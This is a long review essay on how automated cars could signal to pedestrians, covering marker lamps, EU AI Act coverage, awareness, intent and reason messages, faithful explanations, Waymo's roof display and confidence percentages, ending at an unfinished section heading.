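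People can't tell from a coloured lamp that a car is driving itself unless they have learned what the colour means. In Nottingham, Large and colleagues lit a blue-green strip above the windscreen to show that the car was in autonomous mode. The public had not been taught what the strip meant, and only about half of the survey respondents believed that the car was driving itself. In two of the three designs the strip also carried other signals, so the study did not isolate the effect of a marker lamp. Still, the result suggests that designers could not rely on a new lamp until after a public campaign or years of use.

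If only some manufacturers fit turquoise lamps to their automated cars, people who know what the lamps mean may assume that a car without one has a human driver. They would then be wrong about any automated car without a lamp, which they might otherwise have looked at more carefully.

Other remedies depend less on a code. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, describes self-driving shuttle buses with distinctive livery, their own stop signs and coloured dots painted along their route. The signs stay up when the bus is elsewhere, so people can learn about it before they have to decide anything. The researchers also suggest covering robots in driving lessons and in information for residents. Signs and painted dots work well for a shuttle with one route, but a taxi service that covers a whole city can't paint every street.

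Høystad's eight guidelines cover more than showing that a machine is automated. Four concern ownership: display the operator's name, make a responsible person reachable, show where humans are involved, and show that somebody regulates the robot. The other four concern purpose, including what the robot is doing now, where it is going and how it benefits the people around it. Høystad compares the ownership information to the company name and phone number on pavement scaffolding.

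In a survey, 62 people viewed AI-generated images of robots and rated the robots that followed the guidelines as significantly more acceptable than those that did not. However, the respondents had nothing to do but look at pictures. The woman at the kerb could not read a company name, a destination and a justification while deciding whether to cross. Most of this information is better suited to people who see the same vehicle repeatedly, or who want to complain after it has blocked their way.

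### The case for and against labelling

Supporters of labels argue that people have a right to know what they are dealing with, and some evidence suggests that people want to know. The cyclists in Delft felt safe around the car but still said they needed to know whether it was driving itself. People in the Swiss trial looked for a person in control, which a label could have made unnecessary.

The practical case is strongest when someone is sitting in the driver's seat without driving. Hjemly and Alsos point out that a pedestrian may not know whether to deal with that person or the vehicle, and could cross at the wrong moment. A friendly wave from a passenger might look like permission to go. Because the driver's seat is occupied, a lamp may be the only clue that the vehicle is driving itself.

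Opponents worry that people will exploit a marked car because they expect it to stop for anyone. Large and colleagues mention earlier field studies in which pedestrians played with a supposedly driverless car to test its sensors or behaved aggressively towards it. One of their own respondents had seen the car before and was "curious to see if it would stop or not". Manufacturers also take the risk seriously. Tran and colleagues found a General Motors patent for dealing with hostile road users, in which the car first warns them, then takes another route or notifies the authorities.

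The opposite worry is that a label could frighten pedestrians into waiting when they would have crossed calmly in front of the same car without one. In Nottingham, six of the 43 people waiting to cross went behind the car, took another route or changed their minds. Large and colleagues had no ordinary car for comparison, so some of the six might have done the same in any traffic. At Stanford, only two of 67 people clearly avoided a car with "Autonomous" written on it, both when it was driving erratically.

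A label might also take attention away from the rest of the road. The cyclists in Delft looked at the car more often and for longer when they had to decide whether it had a driver. Because deciding this was their task, the result is weak evidence of how long they would look at a familiar lamp. A lamp that people understood at a glance might reduce the time they spent searching the windscreen.

None of these studies settles the matter, because none compared people's reactions to the same car with and without a marker lamp under the same conditions. The dispute may matter less for driverless taxis, since a prankster can already recognize them by their roof sensors and empty front seats. A lamp would add most to a car that looks ordinary and has someone in the driver's seat, because that is when a pedestrian is most likely to look for a signal from a person who isn't driving.

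### Whether EU law requires disclosure

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Lawyers could argue about whether a car that brakes for a pedestrian interacts with her directly, and whether an empty driver's seat makes it obvious that she is dealing with AI.

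They don't need to, because the duty in Article 50 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to a car's driving system. Such a system is "high-risk" under Article 6(1) because it is a safety component of a product that needs approval from an independent body. The EU's vehicle approval laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by the laws in that section, and Article 50 is not one of them.

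Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but those requirements don't include the duty to disclose AI, which is in a different chapter. Article 50 can apply to a chatbot that talks to passengers if the chatbot has no safety function. A passenger could therefore have a right to learn that the voice in the car is artificial, even though a pedestrian outside has no corresponding right to learn that the vehicle is automated.

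An EU duty to mark automated cars would therefore have to come from vehicle law. Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144, which sets special requirements for automated vehicles, already covers "systems to provide safety information to other road users". That wording is broad enough to include a marker lamp, though it does not mention one.

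## Choosing what to tell: awareness, intent or the reason for a decision

A marker lamp, even one required by law, would not answer any of the questions the woman at the kerb has. She has time to take in one answer, perhaps two, from a display on the car before she has to look back at the road, so a designer has to choose what to tell her. Researchers have mostly treated this as a choice between telling her that the car has detected her and telling her what it will do, and have paid much less attention to explaining why.

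### Awareness or intent

Pedestrians can gather both awareness and intent from one glance at a human driver. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. In one study it cites, 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers. In another, pedestrians whose look the driver returned assumed that the driver had seen them and that they understood each other. The returned look shows only awareness, and pedestrians infer the intent. An external interface can signal either one without the other, which raises the question of which one people need.

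For *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin first asked ten people with interface design experience to sketch ways for a car to communicate with a pedestrian who wants to cross. All 34 sketches showed the car's intent, and 22 also showed its awareness of the pedestrian.

The researchers then built four prototypes, each of which gave both messages. These are the versions they used with a car:

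| Where the signals were | Awareness | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| On the vehicle | A blue light | Red, green and yellow on the same light strip, and a voice: "stopping" or "start" |
| On the vehicle and the street | A voice: "I see you" | The same voice: "cross", and red, yellow and green lights near the pedestrian |
| On the vehicle and the pedestrian | An animated face whose eyes follow the pedestrian | A phone that vibrates when it is safe to cross |
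| On all three | A voice from the phone: "I can see you" | The street lights, and a printed hand that waves |

Ten people tried the prototypes in a corridor, where they could cross in front of a Segway that a researcher steered remotely at 5 km/h. Another ten stood in a closed-off part of a car park while a car approached at 10 km/h. The ethics board did not allow this second group to walk in front of the car, so they gave a thumbs-up if they would have crossed. A researcher drove the car, but participants were told that the people on board were only collecting data. Everyone first encountered the vehicle without an interface, then with each of the four prototypes in random order. The vehicle stopped in some trials but not in others.

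All 20 people considered both messages important, but six of the ten in the Segway study and seven of the ten in the car study rated intent as more important than awareness. One participant explained that once you know a driver has seen you, "you have these expectations that they would slow down but you never know".

That is a good argument, but the evidence for it is weak. If 20 people chose at random between two options, 13 or more would pick a given one about one time in eight. The preference also comes only from a questionnaire. Every prototype combined the two messages, so nobody observed how people crossed with only one of them. People did rate the prototypes above the bare vehicle on average, and they made fewer wrong decisions about crossing with them. But the bare vehicle always came first, so some of that improvement may be due to practice.

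Habibovic and colleagues tested a strip of lights at the top of the windscreen that showed that the car was in automated mode and what it was about to do, but gave no awareness message. They reasoned that pedestrians can already see what a car is doing, but that its next action is hard to predict without a driver to look at. In both of their experiments, a human drove the car while it appeared to drive itself. One experiment, with nine people at a zebra crossing, mainly tested whether the lights were usable. The other, with 24 more people, took place in a car park, where it is less clear who should go first.

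After a short training course, people found the lights easy to interpret. The 24 people in the car park felt significantly less safe around the automated car without the lights than with them. They also felt less safe around the unlit car than around a conventional one. So an interface can make up for at least some of what people lose without a driver, even if it never tells them that the car has detected them. The experiment did not include an awareness message, which might have worked just as well, and the lamp for automated mode may account for part of the effect.

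A cleaner comparison would show people the same approaching car with different messages. The U.S. Department of Transportation has summarised a preliminary laboratory protocol that did this, with 30 participants assessing six designs laid over video. The designs included a pair of "I see you" eyes, a text about yielding, and the symbols for WALK and DON'T WALK. Because the designs differ in form as well as content, even this comparison would not isolate the effect of the content. Someone who does better with the text than with the eyes may find words clearer than cartoon eyes, whatever the message.

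If a display has room for only one message, the evidence slightly favours intent. There is little evidence about reasons, because neither research team gave pedestrians one. Mahadevan and colleagues counted how many sketches showed awareness, intent or both, but had no category for why the car acted. Yet one of the scenarios they gave their designers was a car that cannot stop because of bad road conditions, where a reason would be very useful. Habibovic and colleagues note that a robot can communicate both its goal and its purpose in pursuing that goal, but their lights showed only what the car was about to do.

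### Describing the car or instructing the person

An instruction such as "cross" saves a pedestrian from having to work out what a description of the vehicle's behaviour, such as "stopping", means for her. Some people like such instructions. When a voice said "I see you" and "cross", one of Mahadevan and colleagues' participants heard "a direct acknowledgement that the vehicle wants me to do this". Half of the people in the car study also chose the prototype with this voice as the most effective of the four. However, that prototype also included street lights in the familiar traffic-light colours, so the word "cross" may not have been what they liked.

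The quality this participant liked also makes instructions risky. Like Google's "safe to cross" sign, the word "cross" seems to imply that pedestrians are safe from other traffic as well as from the car. Habibovic and colleagues therefore required that their lights not urge pedestrians to cross.

Instructions also reach people they are not meant for. Suppose a car shows "walk" to a woman at the kerb. A man on the opposite pavement can read it too, but he would have to step in front of traffic coming the other way. A child further along the street, in front of a different car, can also read it. The instruction may be right for the woman but dangerous for the man and the child, while "stopping" is true whoever reads it. A pedestrian light can tell everyone to walk because it is part of a signal that also stops the traffic, but a single car cannot stop the vehicles around it.

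It is also doubtful how far people would follow an instruction. Mahadevan and colleagues describe a field test by Clamann and colleagues, whose vehicle displayed either its speed or a "cross" or "don't cross" symbol. People's decisions depended more on their distance from the vehicle and their established habits than on the display.

On balance, a display should describe the car's behaviour and leave the decision to the person. But she then has to judge whether the car is stopping for her, and the description may not make that clear.

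### What a reason adds

Suppose a van at the kerb a few metres beyond the woman blocks her view of a cyclist who is about to pull out from in front of it. An automated car approaches from her other side, so it will pass her before it reaches the van. The car has a clear line of sight to the cyclist because it is further out in the road. Its software has also detected the woman but predicts that she will wait, so it plans to drive past her and stop beside the van to let the cyclist out.

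The car begins to brake, and its display reads "I see you" and "stopping". Both messages are true, but the woman concludes from them that the car is stopping for her, and she steps into the road between the car and its planned stopping point. The software may react in time, but she doesn't know that she is relying on it to change its plan.

She would have known from the words "stopping for cyclist" that the stop was for somebody else, even if she couldn't see the cyclist. She would also have learned that there was a cyclist nearby, whom she might otherwise have walked in front of.

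Human drivers sometimes give this information without meaning to. In the talk *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (Institute of Design, 2025), Powell describes his team's study of passengers in ordinary cars. A passenger who feels the car slow down may look up, see the driver watching a jogger, and need no further explanation. A pedestrian who can see the driver's face can use the same clue. A driver looking past her towards the far end of a van is probably not stopping for her.

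In another of Powell's examples, a Waymo slows near a cyclist the passenger may not be able to see, and the passenger's screen shows that the car is yielding to the cyclist. That message could be more useful to the woman by the van than to the passenger.

There are good objections to displaying the reason on the outside of the car. A longer message takes longer to read, and a pedestrian may catch "stopping" but miss "for cyclist". Adding signals can also slow people down. One person in Mahadevan and colleagues' car study complained of having to wait for the light, the phone and the waving hand in turn before feeling free to go. The pedestrian also can't tell from the reason how long the car will stay, because the cyclist might be gone in two seconds or might wobble and stop.

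A simpler option is to show "stopping" only when the car is stopping for a pedestrian. The woman by the van would then see the car slow down with its display blank. She would wait if she knew the rule, but otherwise she would have only the car's braking to go on and could make the same mistake. The rule also fails when the car is stopping for another pedestrian.

The case for telling people why a car is stopping is strong but fairly narrow. The reason is most useful when people can't see the cause of the stop, or when several people could each think the car is stopping for them. If a pedestrian is alone on an empty street and the car is stopping for her, "stopping for you" gives her little more information than "stopping".

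In those narrower cases, experience cannot replace the message. One participant in the Segway study thought pedestrians would need strong signals at first and fewer once automated cars were familiar. This may well be true of awareness and intent, because someone who has met a hundred of these cars will have a fair idea of whether they detect people and how they stop. But she cannot know from that experience that there is a cyclist in front of a particular van.

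### Working out the reason

Before a car can display "stopping for cyclist", its software has to establish that the cyclist is the reason for the stop and not just something nearby. One method is a counterfactual test, in which the software removes one factor at a time and checks whether the car would still have made the same decision.

Suppose the planning software gives each option a cost and chooses the cheaper one. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A high cost stands for an outcome that is likely, serious or both. Going ahead costs 2 for the delay it might cause other traffic, 40 for the danger to the cyclist and 3 for the danger to the pedestrian, who will probably stay where she is:

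*C*(go) = 2 + 40 + 3 = 45

*C*(yield) = 12

Yielding is cheaper, so the car yields. The software then repeats the calculation without each road user in turn, assuming for simplicity that the cost of yielding stays the same:

| Removed from the scene | Cost of going | Cost of yielding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 12 | Yield |
| The cyclist | 5 | 12 | Go |
| The pedestrian | 42 | 12 | Yield |

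The car would have gone ahead if the cyclist had not been there, but it would still have yielded without the pedestrian. The display can therefore name the cyclist as the reason, even though the software has detected both people and assigned a cost to each.

The cost of going is 33 higher than the cost of yielding, so removing a factor changes the decision only if that factor adds more than 33 to the cost of going. The cyclist adds 40 and the pedestrian adds 3, so of the two, only removing the cyclist could change the decision.

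This test can miss the reason when either of two road users would be enough to stop the car. If a second cyclist also adds 40 to the cost of going, the total is 85. Removing either cyclist leaves 45, which is still more than 12, so by this test neither is the reason, although the car is plainly stopping for cyclists. Removing both brings the cost down to 5 and changes the decision, so the software has to look for the smallest group whose removal makes the car go. With ten road users there are ten single removals to try but 1,023 possible groups, so it would need to start with those that add the most cost and stop as soon as it found an answer.

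Two people can also be a reason to stop only in combination. Suppose going carries a penalty of 8 for the cyclist, 8 for the pedestrian and 2 for the delay, or 18 in total. Removing either person lowers the total to 10, and the car goes. Both people are therefore necessary for the stop, so the message "stopping for cyclist" would be true but incomplete. The pedestrian would wrongly conclude that the car was not taking her into account, though this mistake would at least lead her to wait.

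The arithmetic also wrongly treats the road users as independent. The pedestrian's cost is only 3 because the software predicts that she will wait, and the car's own braking may encourage her to cross. As soon as she leans forward, her cost goes up, and the reason may change from the cyclist to her, or to both. The software would have to repeat its predictions as well as its planning. A display that switched between "stopping for cyclist" and "stopping for you" within a second would be worse than one that showed only "stopping", so a reason probably has to stay stable for a moment before the car displays it.

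In principle, this is not difficult for a system that keeps separate costs for separate objects. But people choose those costs, and the quality of the reported reason depends on the model behind them. If the software mistakes a litter bin for a cyclist, the test will report that the car is stopping for a cyclist, which accurately describes the software's decision but misidentifies the object.

### When the driving system is learned end to end

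An end-to-end system may contain no separate figure of 40 for the cyclist to subtract, but engineers can still apply the test to its input. They can erase the cyclist from recorded images, run the software again and see whether the car still brakes.

The result is harder to interpret than a change in a sum. Erasing a cyclist may leave a blurred patch or an odd shadow, and the network might brake for that. Other drivers may also be swerving to make room for the cyclist, and if they still swerve after the cyclist is erased, the edited scene is unlike anything in the training data. Convincing edits also take time to prepare, so the method is better suited to checking a car's reasons in the laboratory than to giving them to someone at the kerb.

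A language model can instead write the reason, such as "stopping for cyclist", quickly and in good English. But the sentence must be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the car's behaviour.

A network might learn to slow down beside tall parked vans because, in its training data, people often came out from in front of them. Suppose it slows beside the van, where there happens to be a cyclist. A language model that has learned from human descriptions of traffic would write "stopping for cyclist", because a person watching the video would have written the same. The explanation is plausible and the cyclist is real, but the car would have slowed without the cyclist. If the cyclist rides away, the woman may expect the car to move off, but it will stay put because the van is still there. Omeiza and colleagues' worry about explanations learned only from video of the road applies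 here.

The removal test can expose the mistake. If engineers erase the cyclist and the car still slows, the stated reason was wrong. If they erase the van and the car drives on, the van was probably the reason. By repeating this over many scenes, they could measure how often the system's stated reasons pass the test. Scoring the sentences on how fluent or sensible they sound would not be a substitute, because the sentence about the cyclist would score well.

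Some designs try to tie the words to the driving by having the model write out its reasoning before it chooses a path. The model may still choose its path mainly from the images and make little use of the text, so reasoning written before a decision is not necessarily more trustworthy than reasoning written after it. Engineers can check this by changing the text but not the images. If they replace "cyclist pulling out" with "road clear" and the planned path stays the same, the text was not guiding the car.

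If the path does change, the text influences the driving, so a false sentence could make the car drive badly. A developer may therefore prefer a car that can ignore its own written reasoning when the images contradict it, even though this makes the reasoning less reliable as an explanation. Safe driving matters more to people in other cars or on the pavement than a faithful sentence does. But because the car may not follow its written reasoning, nobody should put such sentences on a display without testing them.

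Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo's system combines "fast- and slow-thinking AI" to predict what other road users will do. The system's explicit objects and planned paths would be a safer source for a display than a rationale in words, because engineers can remove an object from the list and plan again to see whether the decision changes. But a record that contains both a cyclist and a decision to yield does not by itself prove that the vehicle yielded because of the cyclist.

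If a system cannot reliably establish the reason for its decision, it is better for the car to show only what it is going to do. Someone outside the car who reads "stopping" knows they have to judge for themselves whom it is stopping for, while a false reason would make them think they already knew.

### Waymo's roof display

Waymo's taxis already display some reason messages on their roofs on public streets. In November 2018 the company had no special signals of this kind, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), although several competitors were trying out lights and screens. Waymo began studying them in 2019, and in 2023 it announced two messages for the car's roof dome, which has LEDs all the way round.

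Types Digital's *How will driverless cars ‘talk’ to pedestrians?* (2023) describes two messages that Waymo's cars display. Pedestrians in front see shifting grey and white rectangles, which mean that the car is yielding to them. Drivers behind see a yellow pedestrian symbol, which means that someone is crossing. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* gives the same account. Orlee Smith, a senior product manager at Waymo, phrased the message to drivers behind as "This Waymo is stopped because it's yielding to a pedestrian."

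That "because" makes it a reason message, as in the similar example from Atakishiyev and colleagues. If the driver behind assumes that the taxi has broken down or is waiting for a customer, he might overtake it and drive towards a pedestrian he cannot see. The yellow symbol gives him a reason to stay where he is. Like the woman by the van, he cannot see the person who caused the stop because a vehicle blocks his view.

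The dome can also show that a rider is getting out, as Waymo (2023) illustrated when describing how it tries to keep cyclists from hitting opening doors. The signal warns cyclists and also shows why the vehicle has stopped, so a pedestrian who understood it would not think the vehicle had stopped to let them cross.

At least one message on the dome is about awareness. After a collision, a Waymo car may drive on to find a safe place to stop, which could look like fleeing. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* tells the other people involved to look for a light on the dome, which indicates that the driving system is aware that something has happened. An awareness message is enough at that moment because those people most urgently need to know whether the system has detected the collision.

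Waymo's more recent descriptions focus on the front of the dome. *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) mentions "easy-to-interpret iconography" that shows pedestrians the car is yielding to them. In his 2025 talk, Powell said that the signal appears at stop signs when the car is already waiting there, but not at traffic lights. His team chose this situation because pedestrians were unsure what a stopped or stopping car would do, and a stationary car cannot use movement to show them. Neither account mentions the yellow symbol at the back, so it is unclear whether the cars still show it.

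The company's account of the front signal has also shifted. In 2023 Smith said the hardest part was to avoid seeming to tell other people what to do. The signal was meant to let a pedestrian think that the Waymo was yielding and would not drive off just then. Powell, by contrast, summed it up as "we see you" and "it's okay to cross", which combines an awareness message with something very close to an instruction.

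He said in the same talk that people often can't tell whether a signal describes what the car will do or what they should do. It may be impossible to separate the two completely, because anyone who learns that a car is yielding to her will take it as permission to cross. But the wording still matters, because if another car overtakes the waiting Waymo, "it's okay to cross" is no longer true, while "yielding to you" still is.

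It is also uncertain whether pedestrians understand the rectangles. Smith said in 2023 that this was "going to be a learned signal" and that nobody would know what it meant on first seeing it, though Waymo called its icons easy to interpret in 2024. A pedestrian figure is probably easier to recognise than moving rectangles, but a driver could still wonder whether it marks a crossing, a person or a passenger getting in.

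Powell said that Waymo tested signals with people on the roof of its office and now studies street recordings to see how the front signal affects people's behaviour. He gave no results and said the company had barely begun this work. The yellow symbol's value depends on whether drivers overtake a stopped Waymo less often when they can see the symbol.

The car already has the hardware to show the message to the woman by the van. The dome can show symbols in any direction, and the software already names the cyclist on the passenger's screen. If the front of the dome showed a cyclist symbol, she might understand that the car was stopping for someone else, or she might think the symbol was meant for cyclists.

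## Showing how sure the vehicle is

Even if the woman by the van recognised a cyclist symbol on the car's roof, she could not tell how sure the software was that there was a cyclist, or that the car would stop. She would need a confidence message for that, and designers have mostly made these for people inside the car. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first study of showing a car's uncertainty to pedestrians.

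### A display that reads 90% or 20%

Twenty-six people, mostly students and young professionals in Sydney, wore virtual-reality headsets that placed them beside a two-lane street at night. The street had no traffic light or crossing, and pedestrians did not have priority. Participants had to reach a bus station on the other side by walking across a real room. A car with no visible driver came from the right, began to brake 35 metres away, stopped for them and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.

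Each person encountered the car four times. Twice, a screen on the front of the car showed a percentage. The other two times, the researchers tried to express the car's confidence through its braking, an idea they took from robot arms that pause to signal hesitation.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Display, with steady braking | "Pedestrian Detected" and 90% | "Pedestrian Detected" and 20% |
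| Uneven braking, no percentage | Slows from 11 to 4 m/s, speeds up to 6 m/s, then stops | Slows sharply from 11 to 2 m/s, speeds up to 7 m/s, then stops |

The paper gives the car's starting speed as 30 km/h, but the braking patterns use 11 m/s (almost 40 km/h), which is probably right. At the study's steady braking rate of 1.7 m/s², a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 11 m/s, but only about 20 metres from 30 km/h. At the higher speed, people had about six and a half seconds between the start of steady braking and the moment the car stopped.

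Nobody explained the number or the braking patterns to the participants beforehand. After each crossing, they filled in questionnaires with seven-point scales. The table gives the *F* value for each comparison, which compares the difference between conditions with the leftover variation in people's answers. With 26 people, a difference is statistically significant if *F* exceeds about 4.2.

| Rating | Display compared with uneven braking | High compared with low confidence |
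|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the cue | 25.66 | 0.42 |
| How certain the car seemed | 24.00 | 9.94 |
| Intuitiveness | 11.17 | 4.00 |
| Perceived safety | 21.44 | 19.80 |
| Trust | 13.90 | 11.00 |
| User experience | 10.89 | 16.97 |

The display did better than the uneven braking on all six ratings. The high-confidence versions made the car seem more certain and safer than the low-confidence ones, and people trusted it more. They felt safest with the 90% display. They found the jerkier braking pattern less intuitive than the gentler one, but found the 20% and 90% displays about equally intuitive.

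In interviews, 19 people preferred the display and seven preferred the braking, but fewer people understood the number on the display. Seven thought it meant confidence or certainty, and six thought it showed how accurately the car had detected them. Four thought it was the battery level, and one at first mistook the display for an advertisement. The screen also became harder to read as the car drew closer, because people then saw it from an angle.

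Participants disagreed about whether pedestrians should get this information. Twelve said it made them feel safer and ten said less safe. Fifteen thought uncertainty was worth communicating, but eight thought this was unnecessary, including one who said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross."

### What the experiment leaves open

Every version of the car gave some cue about its confidence, so the study can't show whether pedestrians are better off with a percentage than with the green crossing alone. The researchers still conclude that displaying confidence can improve trust and perceived safety. One participant's comment suggests that a number can do harm. The words "Pedestrian Detected" increased this person's trust, but the 20% made them question what the car was doing.

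The comparison between the display and the braking is also unfair, because the car with the display slowed smoothly, while the other slowed, sped up towards the pedestrian and slowed again. People may simply have preferred the smooth braking. Even with 20% on its screen, the smoothly braking car seemed more confident on average than the unevenly braking one, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the steadier movement may be the reason. A fairer test would show people each kind of braking both with and without the percentage.

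The visibility ratings are especially hard to compare because people answered different questions. After seeing the display, they rated how clearly they had noticed the information on the vehicle, whereas after the uneven braking, they rated to what extent they had noticed "anything special" about its deceleration.

The study also did not test whether people trusted the car the right amount. The car yielded in all four trials, so a person who ignored the number and always crossed would have come to no harm. To test whether the number helps people trust the car the right amount, researchers would need trials in which the car sometimes drives on, and does so more often when the display reads 20%. Luo and colleagues left such trials out so that differences in yielding would not obscure the effect of the confidence cues. That was reasonable for a first study of whether people can read the cues,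 but it means higher trust is not necessarily an improvement.

### What the percentage refers to

The 20% on a display could be the probability that somebody is there, that this person wants to cross, or that the car will stop. The words "Pedestrian Detected" suggest the first, but Luo and colleagues describe the number as the car's confidence in the pedestrian's intention to cross and in its own decision to yield.

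These probabilities can differ widely. Suppose the software is 99% sure that it has detected a pedestrian but only 20% sure that she wants to cross. If the car stops whenever there is doubt, as it did in the experiment, the probability that it will stop may still be above 99%. If she takes a displayed 20% as the chance that the car will stop, she will wait even though the car is yielding to her. With a less cautious car, a display of 99% would be more dangerous, because she might step out when the car had detected her but was not going to stop.

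An estimate of whether a pedestrian intends to cross is of little use to her, and it may change while she is reading it. If she pauses to look at the display, the software may treat the pause as a sign that she won't cross and lower its estimate. In the experiment, the displayed percentage stayed fixed, and Luo and colleagues suggest that future studies test displays that update.

Whatever the number refers to, it should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event really happens:

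*P*(event | reported probability = *p*) = *p*

When the software reports 90%, the event should happen about 90% of the time, and the same should hold for every other value. Luo and colleagues chose their percentages for contrast and did not present them as real outputs, but they are a good example of poor calibration. In every trial, a pedestrian had the task of crossing and the car stopped, so whichever event the 20% referred to happened 26 times out of 26.

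A neural network's scores may add up to 100% across its categories without matching real frequencies, so engineers have to calibrate them by comparing them with what happened and correcting them. A calibrated score may still be useless. If cars stop for 95% of waiting pedestrians, a display that always shows 95% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which cars will drive on. Scores can also be calibrated on average but too high on wet nights and too low on dry days.

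### When a number justifies crossing

Now suppose the display gives a calibrated probability *p* that the woman at the kerb can cross safely in front of the car. Let *B* be the value to her of crossing now, *C* the cost of being hit, and zero the value of waiting. On average, she gains by crossing if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *C* is 10,000 times *B*, the threshold is 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. At 90%, the expected value of crossing is 0.9*B* − 0.1 × 10,000*B*, or about −999*B*. At 20%, it is about −8,000*B*. She should wait in both cases, even though 90% looks reassuring and 20% looks alarming.

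Someone who crossed twice a day with a 90% chance of crossing safely each time would be hit about once every five days. Yet one of Luo and colleagues' participants would have felt safe crossing when the vehicle showed 90% confidence, and would have waited at 20%. Another felt insecure even at 95%, which better reflects the risk.

A ratio of 10,000 is probably too low. The woman might lose ten seconds by waiting, and 10,000 times ten seconds is only about 28 hours. Few people would agree to be hit by a car to save 28 hours. A ratio of a million raises the threshold to 99.9999%.

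The formula, however, treats every failure as a collision. If the pedestrian could avoid a collision by jumping back, or the car could by braking late, in nine out of ten failures, and she then lost only the chance to cross, the original threshold would fall from 99.99% to about 99.9%, which is still far above 90%.

She can also see whether the car is slowing down, and she can wait until it has stopped. Her own estimate of *p* should take this into account as well as the display, so it may be safe to cross in front of a stationary car even if its display read 20% when it was 35 metres away.

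The differences that could affect her decision therefore lie very close to 100%. A display that rounds to whole numbers would show both 99.9% and 99.999% as 100%, although the risk is a hundred times higher at 99.9%. Such figures are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 crossings fails, engineers would need about 30,000 representative crossings without a failure. They would need as many again for each type of street or weather they wanted the claim to cover.

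### Robots that show their uncertainty

Confidence displays seem to matter less on delivery robots than on cars. Cumbal and colleagues (2025) tested such displays in two online studies, reported in *Visualizing Confidence in Delivery Robots*. According to Luo and colleagues, the displays made the robots more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures, and people disagreed about how useful the displays were. Luo and colleagues think their own results differed because crossing a road is riskier. This may be true, but they also compared their display with jerky braking, which gave it an advantage.

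More detail does not necessarily help. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people shared control of a robot that gave them feedback on its internal state. In a sorting task, average trust was 5.52 with sparse visual feedback and 4.56 with the baseline system. Richer visual feedback made no significant difference, and no type of feedback did in a shelving task.

A pedestrian who sees a low confidence score can only wait, but other bystanders may be able to give the software information it lacks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, built a white box on wheels that looked like a delivery robot and had it stop at a puddle with leaves in it on a university campus. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the puddle highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. People could answer aloud. Two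 researchers controlled the robot remotely and drove it on once someone had helped.

Passers-by helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. The researchers' foot-traffic estimates imply that roughly 13,000 people walked past, most of whom did not notice the robot. Adding a waving flag made little difference. A beep made more people look but did not significantly increase the number who engaged with the robot. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised it needed help. Another nine had understood that it was in difficulty, and five of these left it alone because it was someone else's property.

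Most of the people who helped enjoyed it. Ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards, six reported no significant change and one trusted it less. However, these were the few who had chosen to stop, and the robot's hesitation had no bad consequences for them, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people would feel about a car that showed its uncertainty while driving towards them. Some believed they were helping the robot to learn, although a person was controlling it. Yu and colleagues worry that companies could depend on unpaid help from strangers, and that some of the help would be unreliable.

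The robot's request made sense because passers-by could easily see that the puddle was harmless. Similarly, a pedestrian knows whether she wants to cross, which a car's software may be unsure of. If the car had already stopped, it could signal this uncertainty, and she could step back from the kerb to let it go. If it was still approaching, she would have little time to work out what the signal meant and respond.

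### Signalling only when the car is sure

A designer can also apply the crossing threshold for the pedestrian. The car would show "stopping" only when the probability that she could cross safely was above, say, 99.99%, and would otherwise leave the display blank. She would not have to interpret a number, and without a signal she would wait, as she should at either 20% or 90%.

Luo and colleagues describe a design by Faas and colleagues that combines a marker lamp with a signal that the car intends to yield. If only the lamp is lit, pedestrians who have learned the system can infer that the car has misjudged the situation or that something is broken. Faas and colleagues recommended teaching people what the missing signal means.

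Luo and colleagues also mention a design in which the car projects a green crosswalk when its software is confident that people can cross safely, and a red one when they should proceed with caution. This conveys more than an on/off signal, but it is doubtful whether the extra level helps. Many people would take red to mean that they must not cross, while others might take a crosswalk of any colour as an invitation to cross.

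Waiting until the software is sure delays the signal. If the software needed another two seconds in the Sydney scenario, the signal would appear when the car was about 17 metres away, four and a half seconds before it stopped. In some cases the probability would never reach the threshold. The car might then stop without a signal, and a pedestrian who had learned to rely on the signal would wait for it while the car waited for the pedestrian to cross.

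The car can avoid some of these standoffs by stopping even when the software is unsure whether a pedestrian wants to cross, and waiting until she has crossed or walked away. The reliability of its signal then depends mainly on whether the car can stop and stay stopped, which the software can control much better than it can predict what she will do. Some risks remain, such as ice on the road or a person behind her who sees the signal but whom the software hasn't detected.

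A blank display keeps information from pedestrians, and four of Luo and colleagues' participants thought people had a right to know how uncertain the car was. A company could respect that right by publishing how often its cars show the yielding signal and then fail to yield, broken down by weather, time of day and type of street. People could study these figures at home and decide how far to rely on the signal before they next had to cross.

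## What the vehicle's movement already tells people, and when a display adds to it

Even without a display, a pedestrian can see how fast a car is going, how far away it is and whether it is braking. People seem to base most of their crossing decisions on these cues, so a display is worth having only if it adds something to them.

### What pedestrians go by today

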